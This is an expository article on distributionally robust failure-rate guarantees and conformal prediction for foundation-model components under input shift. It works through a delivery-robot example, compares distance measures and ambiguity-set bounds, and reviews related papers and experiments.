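# Distributional robustness guarantees for foundation-model components under open-ended input shift

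## What a distributionally robust guarantee promises about a foundation-model component

A distributionally robust guarantee is an upper bound on how often a learned component fails. It holds for every input distribution within a stated distance, called the radius, of the distribution on which engineers tested the component. If the radius is zero, the guarantee is an ordinary test result, which holds only if conditions in use match those in testing. A larger radius covers more change but raises the bound, which can become vacuous, meaning true but useless.

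Engineers want such guarantees for robot and vehicle components that contain large pretrained models. These components receive inputs that no test set covered, and researchers disagree about whether anyone can justify a particular radius for them.

### Foundation-model components

A foundation model is a large neural network trained on broad data, such as text and images from the internet, and then adapted to many tasks. A foundation-model component is built around such a model and handles perception, prediction, planning or control within a larger system. Perception components often use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text.

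The developers of a network trained for one task, such as reading European road signs, collected the training pictures, know roughly what is in them, and gave the network a fixed list of outputs. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that little of this carries over to a foundation model. A foundation model is pretrained on a huge corpus, then fine-tuned on pairs of instructions and responses, then post-trained on data such as human preferences. Each stage has its own distribution, and many developers disclose the pretraining corpus only in part or not at all. An input can therefore be typical of one stage's data and unusual for another's. The paper's example is a coding instruction in an unusual format, which may be ordinary for pretraining but strange for fine-tuning. A model that gets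 it wrong has failed to follow an instruction, though it may well have the relevant knowledge.

A vision-language model also has a broader interface than a sign reader, which takes a cropped picture from one type of camera and returns one label from its list. The model accepts almost any picture with almost any question. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary* (2026) explains that this lets robots recognise unfamiliar objects and surroundings without retraining for the task. It also means that nobody can write down the full range of inputs in advance.

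Secrecy about pretraining data weakens a statistical guarantee less than one might expect, because the methods below treat the component as a black box. They compare the cases used in testing with the cases met in use, so they never need the training data. Without that data, however, engineers cannot argue that training covered a case that testing missed. They also cannot easily check whether some of the test pictures were in the pretraining corpus. If they were, the component may do better on them than on fresh ones.

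### A delivery robot and its contract

Suppose a delivery robot uses a pretrained vision-language model to label obstacles ahead of it on the pavement. Its engineers photograph 1,000 scenes in the districts where it will work, have people label them, and run the component on each. It fails on four, where a failure means mislabelling at least one obstacle in the robot's path. The calibration distribution is the one these scenes came from. The deployment distribution is that of the scenes the robot meets in use, and it may change from month to month.

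Four failures in 1,000 is a rate of 0.4%, but another 1,000 scenes might have given a different count. The standard correction is the Clopper–Pearson bound, the highest true failure rate at which four or fewer failures would still occur at least 5% of the time. Here that rate is 0.91%, which is the one-sided 95% upper bound. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is 1.02%. The engineers can therefore claim a failure rate of at most about 1%, provided they drew the scenes independently rather than taking 1,000 frames from one afternoon's drive. Suppose also that low speed, a bumper sensor and an emergency brake keep the robot acceptably safe as long as the labelling fails on at most 5% of scenes. On the calibration distribution, the component's failure rate is then about four percentage points below that limit.

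Engineers can write such a claim as a probabilistic contract, which states that if the component's inputs satisfy an assumption, its outputs meet a requirement with at least a given probability. Contracts without probabilities came first. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (Delahaye and Caillaud, 2008) gave an early probabilistic version, meant to let engineers analyse a system's reliability module by module. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a recent tool in which a contract is a pair of formulas, an assumption A and a guarantee G, and a run of the system satisfies the contract when "if A, then G" is true of it. From simulated test runs, the tool uses the one-sided Clopper–Pearson method to compute a lower bound on the probability of satisfaction, along with a confidence level for the bound. A run in which the assumption fails counts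 as a success, so a narrow assumption makes a high probability easy to reach.

For the robot, the assumption might be that the lens is clean and the street is lit, and the requirement might be that every obstacle within five metres is labelled correctly. Having any such requirement is already progress, because learned perception modules normally come without a specification, as *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) observes. Without one, engineers can't verify a module by itself or reason about what the rest of the system can rely on it to do.

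Designers can also use contracts to derive a figure like the 5% tolerance. If two components satisfy their contracts with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, Vin and colleagues give the combination a probability of at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. The confidence in that result is the product of the two confidence levels if the evidence for each component is independent. For example, if labelling and braking each have a probability of at least 99%, with 95% confidence, the pair has a probability of at least 98%, with about 90% confidence. A designer can work backwards from what the whole robot must achieve to the failure rate allowed for labelling.

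The probability in a contract is always defined over a population of scenes. Vin and colleagues make this population explicit by having the user write a program that generates the environments. They note that their result is sound for the simulated system and leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work. The robot's engineers have a similar gap between their 1,000 photographs and the scenes the robot will encounter next winter.

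### Error scores and split conformal prediction

A count of failures ignores near misses. Most of the methods discussed later therefore start from an error score (called a nonconformity score in the conformal prediction literature), which is one number per case that measures how wrong the component was. Suppose, for simplicity, that each of the robot's scenes contains one obstacle. The score could then be one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so a confident correct answer scores near 0 and a confident wrong one near 1.

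Conformal prediction turns such scores into a threshold that a new case will stay under with a chosen probability. The version in common use is split conformal prediction, so called because it keeps the data for training apart from the data for calibration. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set it out in a form that comes to the following:

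1. Fix the component and the error score, using none of the calibration cases.
2. Compute the score on each of the n calibration cases.
3. Choose an error level α. Sort the scores and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new input, report every answer whose score would not exceed the threshold.

With 1,000 scenes and α = 5%, the threshold is the 951st smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the robot reports every label the model gives a probability of at least 0.3. For a figure in a doorway, it might report both "person" and "statue", and the planner can keep the distance a person requires.

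Coverage is the probability that the reported set contains the true answer. Here it is at least 95% if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would leave their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking, so the chance that it lands among the lowest 951 is 951/1,001, just over 95%. Ties can only raise this chance.

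This argument does not depend on the quality of the model. Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that the coverage holds even when the model fits the data extremely badly. A bad model does, however, produce larger prediction sets. At the extreme, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes, one can reach any coverage by reporting every possible label, which makes the guarantee vacuous. The method is still attractive for foundation models because it does not require understanding their inner workings, which nobody can analyse in full.

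The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn, and the set they did draw may give less. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization for Uncertainty Quantification* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this marginal guarantee from a stricter one, which requires the coverage to hold for all but a small fraction of possible calibration sets. The stricter guarantee yields a finite threshold only with enough calibration data. If the engineers accept a 5% chance that their calibration set gives less than the target coverage, the sharpest method compared in the paper needs 59 cases for 95% coverage, 299 for 99%, and 2,995 for 99.9%. The 1% bound on the robot's failures is a guarantee of the stricter type.

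More calibration data can correct for an unlucky sample, but it can't restore exchangeability when the deployment distribution shifts away from the calibration distribution. After such a shift, the new score is no longer equally likely to take each place in the ranking, so the proof no longer applies.

### Distances, ambiguity sets and the radius

A distributionally robust guarantee puts an assumption about distributions in the place of exchangeability. Write P for the calibration distribution and Q for a possible deployment distribution, choose a distance D between distributions, and fix a radius r. The ambiguity set contains every Q with D(P, Q) ≤ r. The guarantee is then

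for every Q with D(P, Q) ≤ r: probability of failure under Q ≤ ε,

where ε is the failure rate that the system can tolerate, 5% for the robot. This is again a probabilistic contract, with an unusual assumption. "The lens is clean" is true or false of a single scene. "The deployment distribution is within r of the calibration distribution" is a property of the whole stream of scenes, and no single photograph can settle it.

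Three distances recur in this literature. Total variation measures the fraction of cases that one would have to replace to turn one distribution into the other:

TV(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A.

*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) uses an equivalent definition of the distance in terms of replacement. If each case from P is paired with a case from Q, the distance is the smallest achievable share of pairs whose members differ.

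The Wasserstein distance measures how far the cases move. It uses the same pairing and asks how far apart the members of each pair lie:

W₁(P, Q) = the smallest average of ‖z − z′‖ over all ways of pairing cases z from P with cases z′ from Q.

Some authors use the largest distance in the pairing instead of the average, and write this version as W∞. Both versions require first choosing how to measure the distance between two individual cases, such as two photographs.

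The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how strongly one must reweight the existing cases:

KL(Q‖P) = the sum over all cases z of q(z) · log(q(z)/p(z)),

where p(z) and q(z) are the probabilities of case z under P and Q. It is not symmetric, so it is no distance in the strict sense, but authors build ambiguity sets from it in the same way; *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives the standard definition of the set of radius r.

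The three can give very different values for the same change. Suppose 10% of the calibration scenes show wet pavement, the share in deployment rises to 30%, and the distribution of scenes within the wet and dry groups stays the same. Total variation is 0.20, the fraction of all scenes that must change from dry to wet. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.3 · log(3) + 0.7 · log(0.7/0.9), about 0.15 with natural logarithms. If making a dry scene wet always moves it by a distance d, then W₁ is 0.2d and W∞ is d.

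Now suppose the calibration set had no snow and 1% of deployment scenes have it, with everything else in its old proportions. Total variation is only 0.01, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite because it divides by snow's zero probability in calibration. A set of distributions built from any divergence in the family that includes Kullback–Leibler can reweight what the calibration distribution already contains but cannot add to it, which Aolaritei and colleagues name as a key limitation. By contrast, a thin film of dirt on the lens alters every picture slightly, so the Wasserstein distance may stay small, while total variation can reach its maximum of 1 because no picture is exactly the same as before.

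### Three kinds of shift

These examples correspond to three changes that an engineer should distinguish. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, gives an example of each from autonomous systems engineering.

In one kind of shift, known conditions occur in new proportions. Sampling bias often causes this, because some situations are too expensive or dangerous to record as often as they occur. The robot meets this shift when customers start ordering later in the evening and the share of dark scenes rises. The engineers already have evidence on dark scenes and only need to give it more weight.

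The review's example of a known condition in stronger form is more rain or fog than the maximum the designers anticipated. The robot's calibration set has drizzle, but the robot meets a downpour. The calibration evidence applies to the new scenes to the extent that errors grow in some regular way as the rain gets heavier, which is an assumption about the component as well as the weather.

Some kinds of input were never sampled. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a Chinese traffic sign in front of a vehicle developed for the European market. The sign lies outside the operational design domain, the set of conditions for which the developers designed the system and made their safety claims, so nobody can assume that those claims still hold. A carnival procession might be a similar example for the robot.

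Reweighting methods, including those based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, describe changes in the proportions of familiar inputs well. Wasserstein distances suit shifts in which familiar conditions become more intense. Of the three, only total variation covers unsampled inputs without a measure of similarity between cases. It limits the share of such inputs but not what they can be, so the bound has to allow for failure on every one of them. The boundaries between these kinds of shift are not firm. Heavy snow could be a stronger form of sleet or a new kind of input, depending on how one describes the scene. Different shifts also occur together, as in Wang and colleagues' example of a clinician who asks about a novel drug in a novel patient population, in a format the model has not seen.

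Foundation models especially complicate the last of the three kinds. A carnival procession that is absent from the calibration set may well appear many times in the pretraining data, and the component may label it perfectly, but the engineers have no evidence either way. Open-ended input shift is a difference between calibration and deployment that has no bound known in advance and may include such unsampled inputs.

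### The dispute over the radius

Statisticians who work on robust guarantees treat the radius as a declared assumption. Long and colleagues assume a "known budget" for the discrepancy between the calibration and test distributions, then ask for the smallest threshold that works for every test distribution within it. How the user gets the budget is a separate question. Their result is conditional, so it remains true even if the shift a given robot encounters exceeds the budget.

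Such conditional claims are common in engineering. In the emergency-braking example of Vin and colleagues, a manufacturer guarantees the accuracy of a laser distance sensor only when the air is free of rain and snow, and the designers rely on that guarantee. The comparison only partly supports the statisticians, because an operator can see whether it is snowing but cannot tell by looking at a street whether the scenes there are within 0.04 of the calibration distribution in total variation.

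*Safe and Assured Foundation Robots for Open Environments (SAFRON)*, a call for proposals from the United States Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) that closed in January 2025, concerns robots that take commands in ordinary language and work in places nobody has prepared for them. It calls current methods of assuring learned systems "inadequate" for foundation models used in this way and gives three reasons: formal verifiers for neural networks work only in narrow scenarios and do not scale to large models, existing training and alignment methods are not very robust, and no method accounts for the complex behaviours and situations that a robot may be expected to meet in an open environment.

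This is a funder's statement of need and contains no experiment. It allows for statistical guarantees, since DARPA expresses particular interest in assurances that "may be probabilistic" as long as their assumptions are clear. DARPA also welcomes proofs that some assurance is impossible, if they apply to state-of-the-art robots. The awards were exploratory, at $100,000 to $300,000 each for about one person's work over at most twelve months.

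Wang and colleagues go further in a May 2026 position paper, arguing that the shifts foundation models face "differ in kind" from those that shaped earlier research. They call a deployment open-ended when its designers can neither list the possible shifts in advance nor bound them. Any method whose coverage depends on a set fixed at design time therefore fails by construction to cover such a deployment. Their examples of such sets include the ambiguity set of distributionally robust optimisation.

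This argument is logically sound and follows almost entirely from the definition. A statistician would agree that without a bound on the shift there is no radius to declare. The argument is weaker where it implies that a set fixed in advance can hold only inputs that somebody foresaw. A total-variation ball of radius 0.04 contains every distribution that keeps 96% of the calibration cases and fills the remaining 4% with anything. Its user doesn't need a list of new inputs, only a limit on how common they will be. The two sides' real disagreement is over whether anyone can know such a limit for a component that accepts almost any image.

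Wang and colleagues also argue that no practical adjustment of a model's parameters would let it handle some inputs, such as questions about events after pretraining or exact arithmetic on long numbers. They sketch the argument and say that a rigorous treatment would need more precise definitions. Even if the argument is correct, it is about improving models, whereas a distributionally robust guarantee bounds how often an unchanged model fails. Such a bound can hold despite these inputs as long as they are rare.

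Their remedy is to surround the model with a system that diagnoses unfamiliar inputs, chooses a response, such as looking something up, using a tool, abstaining or asking a person, and then checks the result. They concede that such systems introduce their own failures and that nobody should assume the whole is as reliable as its parts. They list verification with formal guarantees as future research, so the robot's engineers can't yet get a number from the proposal to compare with the 5%.

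## How an assumed amount of shift becomes a bound on failures

Suppose someone gives the robot's engineers a radius and vouches for it. The bound on failures that the engineers can promise depends on which measure of distance the radius uses. Each measure allows different changes to the inputs, and the bound is the failure rate after the most harmful change within the radius. For several measures, engineers can compute this bound from the calibration results alone.

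### Total variation

Let p be the failure rate under the calibration distribution P. Total variation limits how much the probability of any event, including failure, can differ between P and Q. If Q lies within r of P, the failure rate under Q is therefore at most p + r. It is easy to construct a distribution that reaches this figure: take a share r of the cases that the component gets right and replace them with cases that it gets wrong. A failure rate cannot exceed 1, so

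worst failure rate = min(1, p + r).

The robot's calibrated failure rate is at most 0.91%, with 95% confidence, and the system can tolerate a rate of up to 5%. The guarantee therefore holds for any r up to about 0.041. This is the robot's breakdown radius, the amount of shift beyond which the guarantee no longer holds.

Cutting the component's failure rate from 0.91% to 0.1% would raise the breakdown radius only from 0.041 to 0.049, because the formula counts every replaced case as a failure. The breakdown radius can never exceed the tolerance, so if a system tolerates one failure in 100,000 cases, its engineers must be able to say that fewer than one case in 100,000 will be of a new kind, however good the component is.

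The formula also gives a very pessimistic bound for shifts that only change the proportions of familiar scenes. In the earlier example, wet pavement rises from 10% to 30% of scenes, which is a total variation of 0.20. Suppose that two of the robot's four failures came from the 100 wet calibration scenes and two from the 900 dry ones. In the new proportions, those rates give an overall failure rate of 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 0.22%, or about 0.76%, while the total-variation bound is 20.9%. The bound has to be that high because the ball (the usual name for an ambiguity set defined by a distance) also contains distributions in which a fifth of all scenes are new ones that the component gets wrong.

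### Balls that only reweight

The Kullback–Leibler divergence and its relative, the chi-squared divergence, give tighter bounds for a change in proportions. The chi-squared divergence is

χ²(Q‖P) = the sum over all cases z of (q(z) − p(z))²/p(z).

To get from P to Q, one gives each case a weight q(z)/p(z). The change in the failure rate is then the covariance, under P, between this weight and a variable that is 1 for failures and 0 otherwise. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. For the weights, the standard deviation is at most √r when Q lies within r of P, and for the failures it is √(p(1 − p)). So

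worst failure rate = p + √(r · p(1 − p)), or 1 if that is smaller.

For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the worst failure rate is the largest number f that satisfies

f · log(f/p) + (1 − f) · log((1 − f)/(1 − p)) ≤ r.

The change in wet pavement has a chi-squared divergence of 0.44 and a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.15. The corresponding bounds on the robot's failure rate are 7.2% and 10.0%, well below the 20.9% from total variation.

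The drawback of this tightness is clearest when p is zero. Both formulas then give a worst failure rate of zero at any radius, because a component that never fails on the calibration distribution cannot start failing when the same cases appear in other proportions. It could still fail on new kinds of input, but the balls exclude every distribution that contains them, since the chi-squared divergence, like Kullback–Leibler, is infinite whenever Q includes cases that are impossible under P. Every Q in the ball must therefore be absolutely continuous with respect to P.

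These bounds can be loose even when a condition such as snow is possible in calibration but rare. Suppose 0.01% of scenes in the calibration distribution have snow, compared with 1% in deployment. The chi-squared divergence is then about 0.98, and the bound on the robot's failure rate is 10.3%. Total variation gives a bound of 1.9% for the same change.

This limitation applies to only some f-divergences, including Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared. Total variation and the Hellinger distance are also f-divergences, and both stay finite when new inputs appear. Aolaritei and colleagues attribute the limitation to the whole family, although they note elsewhere in the paper that total variation is an f-divergence.

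### Certificates for black-box models

*Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses the Hellinger distance in an early attempt to certify large networks without analysing them. Most earlier certificates in its comparison used Wasserstein balls and required the model or its loss to be smooth. The only test dataset listed for any of them is MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. The paper's method requires only that the loss has a known maximum.

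The squared Hellinger distance is

H²(P, Q) = 1 − the sum over all cases z of √(p(z) · q(z)).

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no cases. Weber and colleagues treat the square root of each distribution as a vector of length one. The distance fixes the angle between the vectors for P and Q, and elementary geometry then limits how far the average loss can move. The resulting bound depends on the mean and the variance of the loss under P. When the loss is simply 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, it reduces to

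worst failure rate = p + a(1 − 2p) + 2√(a(1 − a) · p(1 − p)), where a = 1 − (1 − r²)²,

for radii small enough that the bound has not yet reached 1. The quantity a has a concrete meaning: it is the largest share of entirely new inputs that any distribution in the ball can contain. A Hellinger ball thus admits some new inputs and some reweighting, and the bound covers both at once.

The table applies all four formulas to the robot, with p = 0.91%. Each cell uses the smallest radius that covers the shift.

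| Distance | Wet scenes rise from 10% to 30% | 1% of scenes have snow, unseen in calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | radius 0.20, bound 20.9% | radius 0.01, bound 1.9% |
| Hellinger | radius 0.18, bound 12.0% | radius 0.07, bound 3.8% |
| Kullback–Leibler | radius 0.15, bound 10.0% | no finite radius |
| Chi-squared | radius 0.44, bound 7.2% | no finite radius |

The ranking reverses between the columns, so an engineer who doesn't know which kind of shift to expect cannot pick the best distance. For the wet pavement, all four bounds are above the robot's 5% tolerance, although the failure rate would rise only to about 0.76%. The bounds are this high because they cover the case where the scenes that become more common are exactly the ones the component gets wrong.

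Engineers have only a sample from P, so Weber and colleagues estimate the mean and variance of the loss from the sample, add a margin for sampling error, and put the results into the formula. They cannot draw the Hellinger ball around the sample itself, because any continuous distribution is at the maximum distance of 1 from a finite set of points. They applied the method to EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier, and BERT, an early pretrained language model. They describe their ImageNet result as the first non-vacuous certificate of this kind on a dataset of that size.

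Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024), in *C-RAG*, applied the approach to language models that look up documents before answering. Their loss measures how little the generated text overlaps with a reference answer. They compute an upper bound on the average loss from calibration data, then enlarge it to cover every distribution within a Hellinger radius. On four language datasets, the bounds were close to the observed losses and remained non-trivial up to a radius of 0.2. By the formula for a, up to 7.8% of inputs can be entirely new at that radius. The experiments contained no new kinds of input, because Kang and colleagues created the test shifts by reweighting existing samples, but the theorem also covers such inputs if the shift stays within the assumed radius.

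### Wasserstein distance

None of these bounds takes into account how similar cases are to each other. The Wasserstein distance does, but deriving a bound from it requires knowing how strongly the component reacts to small changes in its input.

Suppose the loss changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two cases, that is, |ℓ(z) − ℓ(z′)| ≤ L · ‖z − z′‖. Pair each case from P with one from Q. The losses within a pair differ by at most L times the distance between its members, so the average losses differ by at most L times the average distance. The best possible pairing makes this average distance equal to W₁(P, Q), which gives

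average loss under Q ≤ average loss under P + L · r.

Failure itself does not satisfy the condition. It jumps from 0 to 1 at some point, so no finite L exists. Engineers can get around this by leaving a margin. Say the component fails when its error score exceeds a threshold t, and choose a margin m. Replace the jump by a ramp that rises steadily from 0 at a score of t − m to 1 at a score of t. If L now bounds the sensitivity of the score, the ramp has a sensitivity of L/m, and

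failure rate under Q ≤ (share of calibration cases with a score above t − m) + L · r/m.

For example, with L = 4, r = 0.002 and m = 0.2, the average score can rise by at most 0.008, but the last term is 4%. That is most of the robot's tolerance. The two figures differ because W₁ limits only the average movement, so a few scenes may account for all of it and cross the whole margin while the rest stay where they are.

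W∞ rules this out because it limits how far any single case can move. Every score then rises by at most L · r, so raising the threshold by L · r restores the original coverage exactly.

All of this depends on a trustworthy value of L. Computing L exactly is NP-hard even for standard ReLU networks, whose units set negative values to zero. Weber and colleagues note that for large networks, the resulting certificates quickly become impractical to compute or too loose to guarantee anything. For the transformers inside most foundation models, L also depends on where engineers measure the distance.

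### Lévy–Prokhorov distance

Real deployments combine small changes to most inputs with large changes to a few. The Lévy–Prokhorov distance, which Aolaritei and colleagues brought into conformal prediction, has one parameter for each kind of change. We again pair cases from P with cases from Q, and choose a distance η that counts as small. The Lévy–Prokhorov distance is the smallest share of pairs more than η apart that any pairing can achieve. The ball with parameters η and ρ contains every distribution Q for which this share is at most ρ.

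Any distribution in the ball results from moving each case by up to η and then replacing up to a fraction ρ of the cases with arbitrary ones. The ball is a total-variation ball when η = 0 and a W∞ ball when ρ = 0.

If both parameters refer to the error scores, the two steps translate directly into corrections to the threshold. To keep a coverage of 1 − α for every distribution in the ball, Aolaritei and colleagues prove that the threshold must be

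(the score at level 1 − α + ρ of the calibration distribution) + η.

The replaced cases may all have very high scores and so account for ρ of the permitted miss rate, which means the threshold must cover an additional share ρ of the calibration scores. The scores of the remaining cases may each have risen by η, so the threshold must also rise by η. If the threshold stays at q, coverage can fall to the share of calibration scores below q − η, minus ρ. When η = 0, this reduces to the total-variation formula.

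Suppose the robot has 1,000 scores and a target coverage of 95%. Without shift, the threshold was the 951st smallest score, 0.7 in the earlier example. With ρ = 0.02, the formula, including its small correction for a finite sample, gives the 972nd. If that score is 0.8 and η is 0.05, the new threshold is 0.85, and the robot must report every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.15 instead of 0.3. If the 972nd score were 0.96, the threshold would exceed 1 and the robot would have to report every label it knows. If ρ reaches 0.05, the replaced cases alone can account for all the permitted misses, so no finite threshold guarantees 95% coverage.

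The shift usually begins in the inputs. If the score changes by at most k per unit of change in the input, a shift of (η, ρ) in the inputs becomes a shift of at most (kη, ρ) in the scores. The share ρ doesn't change, so only η needs a sensitivity bound. Aolaritei and colleagues tested this on MNIST and ImageNet by adding random noise to every pixel and giving up to 5% of the test images a wrong label. They report that estimating k from data tends to give a loose bound, so they used k = 2 instead, which kept coverage above the 90% target in every test. The theorem requires a k that holds everywhere, so this success is empirical.

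In those tests, the researchers knew ρ and the noise level because they had created the shift themselves. A third test used iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs whose deployment pictures came from cameras at new locations. Nobody knew the right parameters for this shift, so the researchers tried a grid of values and measured the coverage for each. The best combinations reached 90% coverage with prediction sets of about seven of the 182 possible classes. A Lévy–Prokhorov ball of useful size can therefore describe a natural shift, but the researchers needed the labelled deployment pictures to find it. They leave automatic ways of estimating the parameters to future work.

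### Letting the radius grow without limit

If no limit on the shift is assumed, the ambiguity set is the set of all input distributions. The worst average loss over this set is the largest loss on any single input, because no average can exceed the largest value and the set includes the distribution that produces the worst input every time. The worst failure rate is therefore 0 if the component is right on every possible input and 1 if it is wrong on even one.

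The statement about distributions then becomes one about every individual input, and the calibration data matter only if they contain a failure, since a single failure refutes the claim. The robot failed on four of its 1,000 scenes, so its bound is already 100%. For a component with no known failures, someone would have to prove correctness over the whole input space. Formal verifiers attempt such proofs, but DARPA's call for proposals noted that they do not scale to large models.

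The total-variation formula reaches this limit at r = 1 − p. A Kullback–Leibler ball never quite reaches it, because even a very large ball contains only inputs that were possible in calibration. The limit also matters for security, because an attacker who can choose every scene the robot sees can repeat one failing scene indefinitely. The only total-variation radius that always covers this attack is 1.

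### Corrections tested on images, questions and vehicle paths

Long and colleagues provide the most detailed recent test of such corrections. They extend the Lévy–Prokhorov threshold to the stricter guarantee described earlier, which here requires at least 90% of possible calibration sets to reach the target coverage. All of their experiments use calibration sets of 1,000 cases and a target coverage of 90%. One way to meet the stricter requirement is to raise the threshold's level by a further 0.034. With ρ = 0.02, the threshold is then the score at level 0.954, plus η. Another way, taken from distributionally robust optimisation, is to add a second fixed amount to the threshold's value.

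The image experiments used a ResNet-152 classifier trained on ImageNet. The test pictures came from ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet pictures with artificial corruptions at five levels of severity, and the corruptions tested were Gaussian noise, motion blur and fog. Each of 200 trials drew 1,000 clean pictures for calibration and used the corrupted versions of the other 49,000 for testing. Ordinary conformal prediction, which does not correct for shift, had a mean coverage of 0.87 at the mildest level of Gaussian noise and 0.50 at the most severe.

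The corrected methods used the same budget at every level: η = 0.008 for W∞, and η = 0.002 with ρ = 0.020 for Lévy–Prokhorov. Long and colleagues chose the Lévy–Prokhorov budget so that Aolaritei and colleagues' method would average 90% coverage at the mildest level. The results at that level of motion blur were as follows.

| Correction | Mean coverage | Trials reaching 90% coverage | Median set size | Trials returning all 1,000 classes |
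|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.874 | 1.5% | 1.8 | 0% |
| W∞, raised level | 0.948 | 100% | 4.4 | 3.0% |
| W∞, added amount | 0.918 | 73.0% | 2.7 | 3.5% |
| Lévy–Prokhorov, average coverage only | 0.907 | 74.5% | 2.5 | 0% |
| Lévy–Prokhorov, raised level | 0.960 | 100% | 6.8 | 0% |
| Lévy–Prokhorov, added amount | 0.967 | 98.0% | 10.7 | 34.0% |

The Lévy–Prokhorov threshold with a raised level performed best. It met the stricter requirement at the two lowest severities of all three corruptions and then declined. The version with an added amount held up longest and still reached its target in roughly 40% of trials at the highest severity, but only by returning every class. These results are consistent with the theorems, because at high severity the shift exceeded the budget and the guarantee no longer applied. But they show that a budget fitted to light noise does not protect against heavy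 noise. Long and colleagues could detect the failure because they had labels for the corrupted images.

A larger budget would extend the protection but also enlarge the prediction sets, by an amount that depends on which parameter grows. Set sizes grew steeply with η and much more gently with ρ. The error score in these tests is the same as the robot's, so it cannot exceed 1. If the threshold is already near 1, even a small η raises it to 1 or higher, and the set then includes all 1,000 classes.

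The language-model experiment shows how little room there can be to raise the threshold. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about seven billion parameters, answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, and got 71.7% right. Calibration and test questions came from the same pool, so there was no shift and the methods only had to correct for chance variation in the calibration sample. Adding 0.002 to the threshold produced a set with all four options in 1.9% of trials, and adding 0.003 did so in 16.0%. The model was wrong on more than 28% of questions, and a 90% target allows only 10% of scores to lie above the threshold, so the threshold has to sit among the scores from questions it got wrong. Many of those scores are close to 1 because the model was confident. The versions with a raised level never returned all four options and returned about two on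 average.

For vehicles, the task was to predict where a car would be in six seconds, using 49,787 recorded paths from nuScenes, a driving dataset. The predictor assumed that each car would keep its current speed and heading. Its error is a distance in metres, and the prediction set is a circle around the predicted position. Calibrating in Boston and testing in Singapore made little difference, because the predictor doesn't use any information about the streets. The 90th-percentile error was 23.9 metres in one city and 23.7 in the other. Calibrating on cars going straight and testing on turning cars raised that error from 20.2 to 29.7 metres and cut the coverage of the uncorrected method to 0.669.

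The corrections restored coverage to between 0.905 and 0.969, and the radius of the circle grew from 20 metres to between 30 and 37. An error in metres has no maximum, so the set can never contain everything and is never vacuous in the formal sense. But a circle more than 60 metres wide is of little use to a planner that needs to know where a car will be. The W∞ budget was 8 metres, close to the 9.5 metres by which turning had raised the 90% error. Someone who had only recorded straight driving would have had no obvious reason to choose 8 metres.

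These experiments confirm that the corrections behave in line with the theorems, but they are less informative about foundation models. The shifted tests used an ordinary image classifier and a predictor with no learned parts, while the only large pretrained model, Qwen, was tested without shift. The image corruptions were also stronger forms of familiar conditions, with no new objects or classes. Long and colleagues describe the budget as an open problem and call for methods that estimate it from data and account for the estimation error.

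### Certificates for language models without a radius

Several recent certificates for language models avoid the problem by holding the input distribution fixed. *BEAVER* (2025) computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that a model gives a forbidden response to a particular prompt. To assess a population of prompts, the user draws a sample from it (300 prompts per task in the experiments) and calculates a confidence interval for the share that are risky. The interval for that population does not extend to nearby distributions.

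*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) states this limit for its own certificate, which covers language models that grade the outputs of other models. The certified distribution depends on the model that generates the outputs, its sampling settings, its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives) and the population of user prompts, which may include deliberate attacks. In the terms used here, the certificate has a radius of zero, so it no longer applies if an operator changes the system prompt after certification.

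*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) reports how a zero-radius guarantee can fail when the data change. The method it tests lets a language model abstain when its confidence is below a threshold, which is calibrated to keep the error rate under a target. The tasks included answering questions and extracting data in a fixed format. The researchers calibrated on one dataset and deployed on another in 16 transfers where the model's error rate without abstention was above the target. The method missed the target on 14 of them, and variants that kept adjusting the threshold during deployment also missed it on 14. A separate monitor refused to certify any of the 16, which was safer, but it had to receive the correct answer after each case, and an operator who has those answers has little need of the model.

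## Measuring distance on raw inputs, on embeddings or on error scores

A radius of 0.05 has no meaning until the engineers say in which space they measure it. They can compare the calibration and deployment scenes pixel by pixel, by their embeddings (the lists of numbers that the first part of the model, its encoder, produces from the images), or by the component's error scores. The same change in the weather produces a different distance in each space, and the engineers need different knowledge in each to turn that distance into a bound on failures.

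### Pixel distance and the correct answer

Suppose each of the robot's pictures has a million pixels, each with red, green and blue values between 0 and 1, and that "clear" is one of the labels the robot can give. The usual distance between two pictures is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared differences over all three million values.

Suppose a thin chain across the pavement appears in a picture as a line of 200 pixels, each differing from the paving behind it by 0.3 in every colour. The Euclidean distance between the pictures with and without the chain is √(200 × 3 × 0.3²), or about 7.3, and the correct label changes from "clear" to "chain". If the sun then comes out and raises all 3,000,000 values in the picture by 0.1, the picture moves by √(3,000,000 × 0.1²), or about 173, but the correct label stays the same.

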